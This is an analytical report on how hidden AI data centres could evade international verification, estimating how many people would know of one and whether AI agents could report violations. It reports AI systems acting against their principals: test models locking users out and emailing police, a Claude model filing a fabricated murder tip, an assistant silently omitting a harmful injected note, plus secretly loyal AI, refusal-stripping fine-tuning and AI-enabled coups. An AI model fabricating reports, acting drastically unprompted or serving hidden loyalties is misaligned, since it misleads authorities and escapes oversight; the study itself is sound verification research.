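In June 2025 the supervisors of Pima County, Arizona, approved a land sale for a data centre near Tucson called Project Blue, while a confidentiality agreement prevented officials from naming its intended user. The next month a local news site found Amazon Web Services named in an old county memo. Residents were already protesting about the water and electricity the site would need. In August Tucson's city council voted unanimously against annexing the land, a step the developer had wanted so that it could use the city's water.

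The city of The Dalles, Oregon, treated the amount of water used by Google's data centres as Google's trade secret. It went to court to keep the figure from *The Oregonian* newspaper, which had asked for it under the state's public records law. The city gave up the case in December 2022 and released the records, which showed that Google had used more than a quarter of the city's water the previous year.

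In both cases reporters obtained the secret from government records, to which they had legal or practical access because the projects were civilian. The data centre's existing or planned location was also publicly known. A government with a classified project could exempt it from local permits and prosecute an official who passed on a memo. Even so, someone in the planning office or the water department might know that a large site had no ordinary paperwork, and could tell a verifier.

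Confidentiality is so common among ordinary data centres that a code name or an official's silence is weak evidence of a violation. Questions from local officials can still delay a project. In Wilmington, Ohio, the planning commission postponed a decision on a proposed Amazon data centre because of "unanswered questions", according to GlobeSt. An operator hiding a violation would have to lie in response to such questions or build somewhere nobody asked them.

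### Knowing who owns the chips but not where they are

Epoch AI has steadily located more of the world's AI computing. In November 2025, its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 American sites with about 15 percent of world capacity. The share had risen to 26 percent by the end of March 2026, according to *Largest AI Data Center*. By September it was 44 percent, across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and it reached 46 percent in early December. Much of the computing missing from the first catalogue was therefore not secret, and Epoch AI had not got to it yet.

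Koopmanschap and Barten compare the original 15 percent with the 78 percent of the world's frontier AI chips, or 15.7 million of 20.2 million, that Epoch AI had traced to the companies that owned them. (Koopmanschap and Barten call these chips, but Epoch AI measures the total in H100-equivalents.) The 15 percent was already out of date, since Epoch AI had located 5.2 million of the 20.2 million by March, but that was still only a third of the amount it had traced to an owner.

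The figures differ because Epoch AI has to find a building and estimate what is inside to count a chip as located, but works from sales to assign it to an owner. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that the ownership estimates combine chipmakers' statements about their revenue with analysts' estimates and news reports of large purchases. For example, Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and analysts estimate how much each one bought. Assigning chips to owners is easier because a few buyers dominate the market. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* puts the combined share of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at 71 percent at the end of 2025.

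None of this shows which country or building a chip is in. It also doesn't show who uses the chip, because Epoch AI assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them. A developer could rent thousands of chips for forbidden training, and they would still be listed under a well-known cloud provider.

The 4.5 million H100-equivalents without a named owner are not all suspicious. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of them to Chinese buyers as a group. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller cloud companies, state-backed projects, businesses and research laboratories, many of which a more thorough search could identify. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million remain unaccounted for, which would still be enough for 100 sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents each. In calculating their limit on the size of a hidden cluster, they also assume that the violator is not one of the known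 owners. A company or government that had bought its chips openly could move some of them to an undeclared site without changing the sales records.

Researchers have found one hidden flow of chips from public statistics alone. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. It estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, about a third of the country's total. The customs figures suggest how many chips crossed the border, but finding the buildings they went to would take other evidence, perhaps from a driver or an installer.

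*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends focusing on chips rather than buildings, partly because few companies make them. A violator could also train one model across several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each, none of which would stand out to neighbours. Tracking new chips from the factory could prevent this, but it would not locate chips that disappeared before tracking began.

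### Some countries are easier to watch

The open-source record is best in the United States, where local governments put many permits online and reporters can request others, though practice varies by place. Elsewhere, Epoch AI often has fewer documents and its visual clues are less reliable. Chinese substations, for example, are often indoors instead of in an open yard.

Most sites in Epoch AI's catalogue are American, although Epoch AI is adding more from other countries. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips implies that China had about two million H100-equivalents, roughly a tenth of the world's total. Outsiders can study a Chinese site once they know about it. In November 2026 Epoch AI described a Huawei data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, with about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, or some 77,000 H100-equivalents. That is nearly eight times the size below which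 physical detection starts to get difficult, and the operator was not trying to conceal the site.

This imbalance would affect negotiations. Both governments would expect foreign researchers to find an undeclared American site more easily than American researchers could find a Chinese one. So the United States might insist on inspections or on publication of Chinese power and building records, and China might object that the United States had chosen to be open and was not making a concession.

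## How many people does a hidden facility need, and how far can automation cut the number?

Every way of exposing a hidden project through people depends on how many people know about it. Fewer people know about it than work on it, because a labourer who pours a foundation may never learn what the building is for. A verifier needs people who can say that a site exists and holds a lot of AI computing, even if they don't know that the operator had to declare it. Publishing a list of declared sites would help, because an electrician could then check whether their workplace is on it.

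A 130-megawatt facility with 100,000 H100-equivalents could pass the highest proposed training cap, 10^27 operations, in about six months. Its operator would have to obtain the chips, build the site, supply power and cooling, keep the machines working, develop or acquire an AI model, and direct the whole effort.

### Obtaining the chips

At $30,000 each, 100,000 chips would cost $3 billion. If a company bought them openly and then moved them to an undeclared building, the manufacturer's staff would know about the sale but not the destination. A few dozen managers, drivers and warehouse workers would know where the chips went.

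Smuggling could involve more people. Moving 100,000 chips in shipments of 1,000 would take 100 shipments, and if each involved three new people, 300 would see part of the smuggling. Using the same brokers and drivers every time would reduce that number, but each could then reveal much more. Fifty people is a plausible guess for a careful operator.

An operator who also wanted to alter the chips, perhaps to defeat monitoring features built into them, would need help from inside the manufacturer. Someone with experience in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people at the company would normally learn of a change to an existing chip's design. The company's software requires several layers of approval, and its engineers test chips for anomalies.

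### Building the site

Stargate Abilene had about 3,000 construction workers in July 2025 for a planned capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts, or about 2.5 workers per megawatt. At the same rate, a 130-megawatt site would have about 325 workers at a time. This estimate is rough because the July crew may not have been the largest, and a smaller site probably needs more people per megawatt.

The total workforce would be larger than the number on site at any one time, because those who prepare the ground leave before the electricians arrive. If three crews of 325 followed one another, 975 people would work on the site. Perhaps a third of them, or 325, would install racks, electrical equipment or coolant pipes and could recognise what the building was for. Both the number of crews and the share who could recognise the building's purpose are guesses.

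Supplying power and cooling also involves outsiders. In Epoch AI's cost model, everything except servers and networks costs about $12 billion per gigawatt, or roughly $1.6 billion for this site. Much of the money would go to companies that sell transformers, generators and chillers, and some of their employees would know that a customer wanted an unusual quantity. An operator with its own power plant could avoid the electricity company's planners but would need a fuel supplier.

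An operator can avoid much of this by fitting chips into a hall that already has power and cooling, which might mean that 40 builders and installers know about the project instead of 325. Prefabricated sections would move some of the labour to a factory, where workers would not need to know the destination. Disguising the facility can instead increase the number of people who know about it. Baker and colleagues note that someone hiding a data centre under water might have to hire one of the few companies with experience of building underwater ones.

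### Keeping the machines running

Running a data centre takes far fewer people than building one. Staffing one post day and night takes 168 hours of work a week, or about five full-time people after allowing for holidays and sickness.

The biggest of these jobs is repair. A hundred thousand H100s would fill 12,500 servers with eight chips each. If each server needed hands-on attention twice a year, for an hour and a half each time, technicians would make about 68 repairs a day. This would take about 100 hours of work, so five technicians would need to be on duty at all times. With two people in the control room, three looking after power and cooling, and two guards, the site would have 12 round-the-clock posts and 60 permanent staff, or about one person for every two megawatts.

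A site a tenth of the size would need more than a tenth of the staff, because it would still need a guard and someone to watch the cooling. Filling four posts around the clock would take 20 people, or about 1.5 per megawatt.

The operator could save labour by leaving broken servers switched off. But if each of the site's servers failed twice a year on average, a fifth would be out of action within six weeks. If each failed once every five years, losing a fifth would take more than a year. Failures also disrupt training, when thousands of chips work on one calculation, more than they disrupt a site running separate copies of a finished model.

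### Developing a model or running one

Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in papers about three prominent AI models or model families. OpenAI listed 287 people for GPT-4, including 85 core contributors. Meta listed 529 for Llama 3, including 222 core contributors, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini, including 712 core contributors.

These lists leave out many people who would know about a secret model. The GPT-4 count excludes Microsoft's staff, although the paper thanks Microsoft's cloud division for designing and managing the infrastructure. The lists probably also omit people who build and maintain data centres, suppliers' employees, and the developers' own product staff.

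However, a violator might need fewer developers than these companies listed, because the companies were making products for the public, while a secret project might serve a single ministry. The core groups for GPT-4 and Gemini differ more than eightfold in size, partly because the companies defined a contributor differently. All three papers also date from 2023 or 2024, before AI agents did much of the development work.

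Many violations would not require a new model. An operator could download a published model, or an AI company could secretly run more copies of a model it developed legally. Either would need people to install the model, distribute work across the servers and set tasks for the copies. Ten people might be enough, whereas hundreds contributed to each of the models above.

Anthropic's monitoring suggests that a few people can also oversee a very large number of AI agents. Its agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and only the 50 or so with the highest priority go to human reviewers. Two or three people could probably read that many. But these reviewers look for dangerous behaviour, and checking whether the agents had done good work would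 take more people.

### How much of the research can agents do?

The difference between developing and running a model is shrinking as AI agents take over research tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in March the company's agents, working without human help, completed 23 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and in October they completed 46 percent. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

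Between August and mid-October, the agents succeeded 79 percent of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of the time when writing code to run and serve models. Monitoring matters to a hidden project because a long training run needs attention day and night. Their poor results at writing serving code are less of an obstacle, since an operator can often use published software.

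OpenAI could not necessarily dismiss 46 percent of its researchers. The researchers chose which tasks to give the agents, and the company warned that changes in those choices may explain some of the improvement. Someone also has to notice when an agent fails.

A survey of 101 people at OpenAI gives a more direct idea of how far agents could shrink a team. The median respondent would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). If that judgment is right, about 320 people with agents could match the output of Llama 3's 529 contributors without them. But the question was hypothetical, and respondents did not have to give up any staff.

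Researchers are also using agents much more. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's research used 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday by mid-August. In its November report, the company put the average at 5.7 per researcher, counting eight hours of running time as a workday. An agent can run for eight hours without producing anything useful, so these figures do not show how many people the agents could replace.

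Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes an index of how far AI has taken over the company's research. The index weights each kind of task by the human working time it takes. In August 2026 the company's AI system, Claude, led 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. The exact percentages are uncertain because the index relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

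The agents' research judgment is still a weakness. OpenAI researchers complained about it in interviews, and when they discussed ideas behind the GPT-6 Astra model, they credited people. But they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

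There is also evidence that agents can already do better than people on some open-ended problems. IFP, an American think tank, describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers had five to seven days to propose and test ideas on an unsolved problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97 percent and the people by 23 percent.

An AI developer can use agents to work faster or to employ fewer people. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, but it had no controlled experiment to confirm this. A secret project not in a race might prefer to keep its old pace with fewer people.

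Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI research to be fully automated by 2028, according to IFP. METR's simple forecast is that more than 99 percent of AI research tasks will be automated by 2032. One percent of the work that Llama 3's contributors did would occupy about five people. A project might need more if the remaining tasks required many different skills.

Only an operator with its own strong model could use this automation in secret, because a company selling access to a model could see the operator's requests. The best models are private, so the companies that own them have an advantage, as do governments that can demand their help. Others would have to use a published model or steal a private one.

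### Could robots do the physical work?

Robots would have to take over repair and construction before a large site could do without most of its physical workers. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated robot with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practised ten household and industrial tasks five times each and kept only the notes and code it wrote. It then tried each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

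GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts. It fitted a part onto a cart on a conveyor every time, a task a little like inserting a component into a server. But in 90 attempts, the models together placed only five dishes in a dishwasher rack, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Soft objects are a serious problem for a robot technician because data centres are full of flexible cables and hoses.

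Tests on real robots show a similar pattern. The robotics company XDOF had GPT-6.2 Astra control a two-armed robot in 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. It succeeded 41.2 percent of the time, compared with 19.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). It tied a knot in a rope. It also unfolded a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in all 143 valid attempts. Robots' success rates still tend to drop sharply when a task involves tools, soft objects or complicated contact.

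Robots can be much more reliable at a single repeated job. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a Google DeepMind model that controls a robot using images and written instructions. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot running this model and a companion model picked metal brackets from bulk bins and sorted them into containers. It succeeded 96 percent of the time, though *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026) notes that Google did not disclose the number of attempts or how long they took.

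That success rate would still leave work for human technicians. If a repair had ten steps and a robot completed each one correctly 96 percent of the time, the robot would finish about 66 percent of repairs without a mistake. With 68 repairs a day, about 23 would need a person.

Robots are improving quickly, however. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines several robot benchmarks in one index. Its measure of the best system's relative ability rose more than ninefold in the three months to November, compared with 2.4-fold in the previous year. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80 percent of the time rose from 25 to 43 percent.

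If progress continued at that pace, within a year the best system would complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark. Each would take minutes and cost about $12. But this projects a year ahead from only three months of progress, and Playground also finds that robots are still slow and most real-robot tasks remain unsolved.

None of these tests took place in a data centre, which would be easier for a robot than a home in some ways. The racks are alike, the lighting does not change, and the operator can choose equipment that suits the robot. The robot could also replace a whole server instead of finding and fixing a loose part inside it, and the operator could send the broken server elsewhere for repair or throw it away.

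Construction looks harder to automate. Builders lift heavy loads, adapt to ground conditions and work in spaces that change from day to day. These benchmarks include nothing like putting up a steel frame or connecting a high-voltage transformer. So robots will probably replace many data-centre technicians before they replace builders.

This order matters because builders still know about a site after they leave. If a human crew built a hidden facility in 2027, hundreds of former workers could describe it in 2032, even if robots did all the repairs by then. The people who installed and maintained the robots would also know about it.

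### The same facility with more automation

The table shows estimates of how many people would know about the 130-megawatt facility at three assumed levels of automation. In the "Today" column, developers have access to agents like OpenAI's. In the "Research automated" column, agents do 99 percent of the research. The next column adds robots that do nearly all the building, delivery and repair, which robots cannot yet do.

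| Phase | Today | Research automated | Physical work automated too | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining chips | 50 | 50 | 20 | Assumed |
| Building the site | 325 | 325 | 20 | Crew size scaled from Abilene; number of crews, share who know and figure with robots assumed |
| Supplying power and cooling | 40 | 40 | 10 | Assumed: 15 permanent staff and 25 outsiders today |
| Operating, repairing and guarding | 45 | 45 | 10 | Assumed: nine round-the-clock posts today, two with robots |
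| Developing a model | 320 | 5 | 5 | Calculated from the Llama 3 count by Baker and colleagues, OpenAI's survey and an assumed 99% automation |
| Directing, financing and keeping the secret | 30 | 30 | 15 | Assumed |
| **Total** | **810** | **495** | **80** | |
| **Total if the operator runs an existing model** | **500** | **495** | **80** | Assumes ten people run the model today, and five with automation |

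Only the figures for the Abilene crew and the Llama 3 contributors are published headcounts, so the totals are rough. The construction figure is the least certain of the large ones. It assumes that a third of the 975 people who worked on the site could recognise it. If all of them could, today's total would rise from 810 to 1,460.

Automating research would remove about 300 people from a project developing a new model, but almost nobody from one running an existing model. In either case, most of the people who remained would be builders. A violator who wanted a small group could therefore gain more by choosing a modest project than by waiting for better research agents. Today, about 215 people would know about a project that put its chips in an existing hall and ran an existing model.

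With robots, the 80 people who remained would mostly buy equipment, design and supervise the site, deal with unusual faults or run the project. A government could reduce the number further by using chips and buildings it already owned. If that left five people who knew about the chips and five who knew about the building work, the total would fall to about 50. Some people might also do several jobs, such as an engineer who looked after both the cooling and the robots. But keeping even one person on site at all times would take about five people.

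## Could the AI systems that replace staff do the reporting?

When AI agents take over research on a hidden project, the engineers they replace are no longer there to report it. Baker and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the agents might report it instead. Such a rule would require developers to train every automated AI engineer to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them.

AI agents would have some advantages over human insiders. They have no families for a government to threaten, and they do not need rewards or asylum. They may also have access to more information. Even the managers of the Soviet biological weapons programme saw only part of it, but an agent that operates the software for a large training run needs data on how many chips the run uses and how long it will last.

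An operator would also run many copies of an agent, and each could report. Suppose an agent tried to report in one out of every thousand tasks that revealed the violation. Over 10,000 such tasks, at least one attempt would be almost certain.

However, an operator can test an agent much more thoroughly than an employee. It could stage 3,000 fake violations on a disconnected computer and would have about a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one attempted report. It could then retrain the agent and test it again. An employer has to judge each employee separately, and a disloyal one can keep quiet until it is safe to talk, whereas copies of a retrained agent would probably all stay silent.

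### Removing the behaviour

Baker and colleagues raise the objection that people working for the operator could remove the reporting behaviour or never train it into the agents. They reply that these people would then be part of the violation, and any of them might report it.

The strength of this reply depends on how many people it takes to remove the reporting behaviour. In 2023 three researchers, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish, used one chip and spent less than $200 to remove most of the refusals that Meta had trained into its Llama 2-Chat models. Reporting behaviour in a newer model may be harder to remove, but a couple of engineers could probably do it with a published model. If they already worked on the hidden project, the operator would not have to tell anyone else about it.

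More people might notice at a large AI company, where staff who test models or approve training runs could ask why a version without the behaviour existed. But the company might have an innocent explanation. Developers already keep versions of their models without the usual refusals so they can test them for dangerous abilities.

An AI agent that refuses to work on a hidden project could be more useful to a verifier than one that reports it. A refusal works even if the agent cannot contact anyone, and nobody has to decide whether to believe the agent. If every capable model refused to work on an undeclared training run, the operator would have to remove the behaviour or hire human engineers, perhaps several hundred of them.

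### Do models report unprompted?

Developers write documents called system cards that describe how their models behave in tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes invented scenarios in which users did something seriously wrong. When Opus 4 could run commands on a computer and its instructions told it to take initiative, it often acted drastically. It locked users out of systems and emailed journalists and the police. In one scenario, it concluded that a drug company was about to falsify safety data from a clinical trial and wrote to the US Food and Drug Administration.

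Earlier Claude models had done similar things less readily. Anthropic warned that this behaviour could misfire if users gave the model incomplete or misleading information, and advised caution with instructions that encourage bold action.

*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025) tested models from several developers in staged cases of misconduct. It counted a model as whistleblowing if the model reported the misconduct to an outside party, such as a regulator, without the user's instruction or knowledge. The whistleblowing rate varied widely between model families. It rose substantially when the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before its task) encouraged the model to act morally. It fell when the task was more complex, and when the model had more tools and a detailed workflow, which gave it obvious things to do other than report.

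The operator of a hidden project controls all of these conditions. It would not tell its agents to act on their conscience, and complex tasks with detailed workflows are normal in AI engineering. A verifier should therefore expect little unprompted reporting from such a project, even if its agents came from a model family that often reports in tests.

A more recent experiment measured how much difference asking for reports makes. In *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?*, Guey, Jahangir and colleagues (2026) gave four AI models simple office tasks, such as checking whether a reservation was still active. The web page with the answer often also contained a note addressed to another AI. Half of these notes were harmless, and the rest asked for something harmful, such as cancelling the reservation and hiding the change. Some notes were in plain English, and others used ROT13, a code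 that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet.

In half of the sessions, the user added one sentence asking the assistant to mention any messages meant for other AI agents. The table shows how often each assistant told its user about a harmful message of this kind, out of 32 sessions in each case.

| Model | Plain note, no request | Plain note, request | Coded note, no request | Coded note, request |
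|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16 | 32 | 0 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0 | 31 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0 | 32 | 0 | 26 |
| **Total out of 128** | **16** | **127** | **0** | **70** |

With plain notes, the request raised the total from 16 to 127. Claude's result for coded notes is hard to interpret because only four of those 32 sessions finished. The provider's filter blocked the model's output in most of the others.

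Guey and colleagues confirmed 11 cases among the plain notes in which an assistant understood a harmful note and kept quiet about it. In one, Gemini wrote privately that the note asked another AI to post the user's draft filename and that it would not comply. It then told the user only that the document needed revision. An agent on a hidden project could similarly refuse one forbidden task and never mention it.

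These assistants reported to their own users, which is easier than contacting an outsider. In a hidden project the user works for the violator, so such a report would only warn the operator that the agent had noticed something. Still, the experiment suggests that models report far more reliably under an explicit rule than on their own initiative. The operator of a hidden project writes the daily instructions, so developers would have to train such a rule into the model.

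### What developers want their models to do

The leading developers currently discourage their models from reporting to outsiders. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic accepts that reporting severe misconduct to an outside party could be right in principle, once other options have failed. But it asks Claude to treat unauthorised whistleblowing as essentially ruled out for now. It says that Claude's judgment is not yet good enough, that mistakes could do great harm, and that society has no arrangements for handling such reports. A 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its rules for how its models behave, also lists whistleblowing among the goals a model should not adopt for itself.

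An international agreement could deal with Anthropic's third reason, though not the other two, by creating an office to receive reports from AI systems. Reports to that office would also be authorised, so they would not clearly conflict with the constitution.

Both companies do want their models to refuse some requests. Anthropic's constitution notes that people who seized power illegitimately have usually needed many others to cooperate, and that AI could remove this check by replacing them. It therefore asks Claude to refuse to help with such seizures of power, as a soldier or official might. This resembles the first half of Baker and colleagues' proposal. However, the constitution covers Anthropic's general-purpose models, and the company says some specialised models do not fully fit it. A government with a secret project would presumably ask for a specialised model or train its own.

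### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

In 2026 Claude sent the police a false report about a real murder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this as one of several cases in which Claude did things it should not have done on real websites.

Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fast model, to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), which quotes the company's report, the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form.

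ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model began its tip with "I may have information regarding this case." The model then wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page about the case. It had seen nobody, and the page did not describe a suspect.

Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The company told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police had not known about the tip until then. They searched the website's records and found that it had gone to spam and never reached investigators, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*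 (2026).

The direct harm was therefore small, and Anthropic described the real-world impact of all these cases as minimal. But police officials had to check their records and meet the company's representatives (*AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police*, 2026). The officials called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

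The model was inventing a task to complete, and the form asked for information about a murder. Because the model was not trying to expose a crime, the case does not show how often a model trained to report violations would be wrong. But it shows that a model can write a plausible report with no evidence, and that its developer can take months to notice.

A false report about a hidden data centre could do much more harm. A verifier might waste one of a limited number of inspections, and the accused government would have to open a military or commercial site needlessly. After a few such mistakes, governments might ignore the next report even if it was true. Checking whether the sender was in a position to know, as with human sources, would be a better safeguard than a spam filter, which could also discard a genuine report. Anyone who had read the Philadelphia page carefully would have noticed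 that it gave no description of a suspect.

### How many false alarms?

Other tests suggest that models sometimes try to report harmless conduct. Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses one AI model to test another in invented situations. In some of these tests, models tried to report companies for putting sugar in sweets or pouring clean water into the sea. The models may have responded to how scandalous the story sounded rather than to whether it involved any harm.

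Guey and colleagues found less cause for concern about false accusations. An automatic check flagged 30 possible warnings of harm in their 768 main sessions without a harmful note. Two AI judges both gave valid verdicts on 20 of these, and they never both called the same warning a false accusation. But the tasks were short and the facts were clear. An agent inside a large company would see classified contracts, code names and unexplained transfers of chips, most of them legal.

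Even a very low error rate could overwhelm a verifier. Anthropic's agents make a billion decisions a month. If one in ten million led to a false report, those agents alone would produce about 100 false reports a month, five times the number of challenge inspections that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows in a country in a year.

A rival could also cause a false report on purpose by planting forged records in a law-abiding company's files, which the company's own agents might then report. In the experiment by Guey and colleagues, the assistants usually ignored harmful instructions they found on a page, but in six of 512 sessions they followed them and gave a false count or disclosed a private filename. A forged record could be harder to resist than these instructions, because the agent would believe it was reporting a real violation.

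### No way to send a report or prove it

An agent can report only the information it has, and it cannot see the building. The operator could tell it that the site was on the verifier's list and give it forged documents to support this. Developers could train agents to demand a digital certificate from the verifier before starting a large training run, but the operator would control the software that the agent used to check the certificate.

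An agent that recognised a violation might have no way to report it outside the facility. A secret facility has good reason to avoid an internet connection, since foreign intelligence services could break in through it. Agents that order spare parts or deal with suppliers would need some outside contact, but agents doing research would not. In an isolated facility, an agent could still tell a technician who did not know that the site was undeclared, but the report would then depend on that person.

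If an agent's message reached the verifier, the verifier would struggle to confirm where it came from, because anyone can write an email and sign it as an AI system. The verifier could not question the agent unless the operator handed it over, and the operator could already have deleted or retrained it. Whistleblower laws protect people, so they would not prevent this. An AI system cannot sue over retaliation, collect a reward or give sworn evidence. The verifier would have to treat its report as an anonymous tip, which could justify an inspection if it included details that inspectors could check, such as the serial numbers of missing chips.

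At declared sites, the verifier could use its own AI system instead of relying on the operator's. Baker and colleagues describe AI auditors that would examine an operator's records and design new tests as they went. The auditor could send the verifier a yes or no on whether the operator had complied, and the operator could then have the auditor's memory erased to protect trade secrets. Baker and colleagues are unsure when such systems will be capable and reliable enough. An AI auditor might detect that chips had left a declared site, but the verifier could not install one at a site it had not found.

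### Systems loyal to a small group

Besides removing the reporting behaviour, a violator may train AI systems to be loyal. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems trained to be loyal to them personally. Some of these loyalties could be secret, and AI systems that help to build their successors could pass the loyalty on. The paper is about seizures of power, but its argument also applies to a hidden computing project. A leader whose AI agents follow any order does not have to persuade hundreds of engineers that breaking an agreement is justified.

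Training AI agents for loyalty also has risks for the operator. The training might fail in situations the trainers had not anticipated, and a leader would find it hard to be sure that the agents were loyal to the leader and not to the engineer who trained them. A cautious operator might want several people to check the training, any of whom could report the project.

Loyal agents could also watch the people who remained. A few security officers cannot read everything that 80 employees write, but AI agents could read all of it, compare it with door records and look for signs of discontent. If a technician asked an agent how many chips the site held, or whether the government had declared the site, the agent could report the technician to the operator.

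## What would still expose a project run by a handful of people?

If AI agents did most of the work and watched the people who remained, a hidden project might depend on the silence of about 20 people. The leak rate p, each person's chance of disclosing the secret in a year, gives a rough idea of how long that silence could last. In the same simple model as before, with N people who decide independently, the chance that somebody discloses it within t years is

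1 − (1 − p)^(Nt)

which is close to 1 − e^(−pNt) when p is small. The result depends on Nt, the number of person-years of secrecy, so 20 people who know for five years pose the same risk to the operator as 100 people who know for one.

### How often do people leak?

The best-known estimate of p comes from *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). David Robert Grimes wanted to know whether thousands of people could have kept quiet about, for example, a faked moon landing. He took three real secrets that insiders had exposed, assumed that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and calculated the lowest leak rate consistent with that assumption.

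| Secret | People who may have known | Years until exposure | Lowest leak rate per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million |
| The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from black men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million |
| Unsound forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

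Grimes deliberately chose high headcounts to favor the secret-keepers, since a higher headcount lowers the estimated leak rate per person. The 30,000 figure counts the NSA's entire staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about PRISM. If only 3,000 people knew, the rate would be about 41 in a million.

The Soviet biological weapons programme had one known defection in roughly 480,000 person-years, or about 2 per million person-years. A rate calculated from a single leak is very uncertain, but this one is close to Grimes's lowest rate.

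The next table applies the model to groups of different sizes over five years. The group size of 80 is the estimate for a 100,000-chip facility whose operator has automated both the research and the physical work. The last two columns use rates far above Grimes's lowest.

| People who know | 4 in a million | 245 in a million | 0.1% a year | 0.7% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 86% | Almost certain | Almost certain | Almost certain |
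| 1,000 | 2% | 71% | 99% | Almost certain |
| 80 | 0.2% | 9% | 33% | 94% |
| 20 | 0.04% | 2% | 10% | 50% |

A team of 20 would have an even chance of being exposed within five years if p were about 0.7 percent a year, some 1,700 times Grimes's lowest rate. But the project might not need five years, because 100,000 H100-equivalents could pass the highest proposed training cap in about six months. At 0.7 percent a year, the chance that one of the 20 would talk in those six months is only about 7 percent.

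Grimes concluded that large conspiracies soon fail. But his figures also imply that about 2,500 people would have a 95 percent chance of keeping a secret for five years, which is discouraging for a verifier.

### What the critics found

*Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a comment on the journal's website, pointed out that the formula in Grimes's paper fails when the number of people changes. Grimes had drawn curves in which the chance that a secret had already come out fell as the conspirators died, which is impossible. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the formula with one that adds up the risk over time. His main results did not change, because they assumed a constant number of people.

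His constant-number formula also differs slightly from the one above. It gives 81 percent instead of 86 for 100,000 people over five years, because it limits how fast leaks can occur in a large group. The two formulas agree for small groups.

Automation protects a secret much better if it comes before the operator hires the workers it would replace, because people who leave a project still know about it. Suppose 500 people know about a site at the start, and robots and AI agents replace all but 20 of them after two years. After five years, the project has accumulated 2,500 person-years in which someone could have exposed it, compared with 100 if the team had been 20 people from the beginning.

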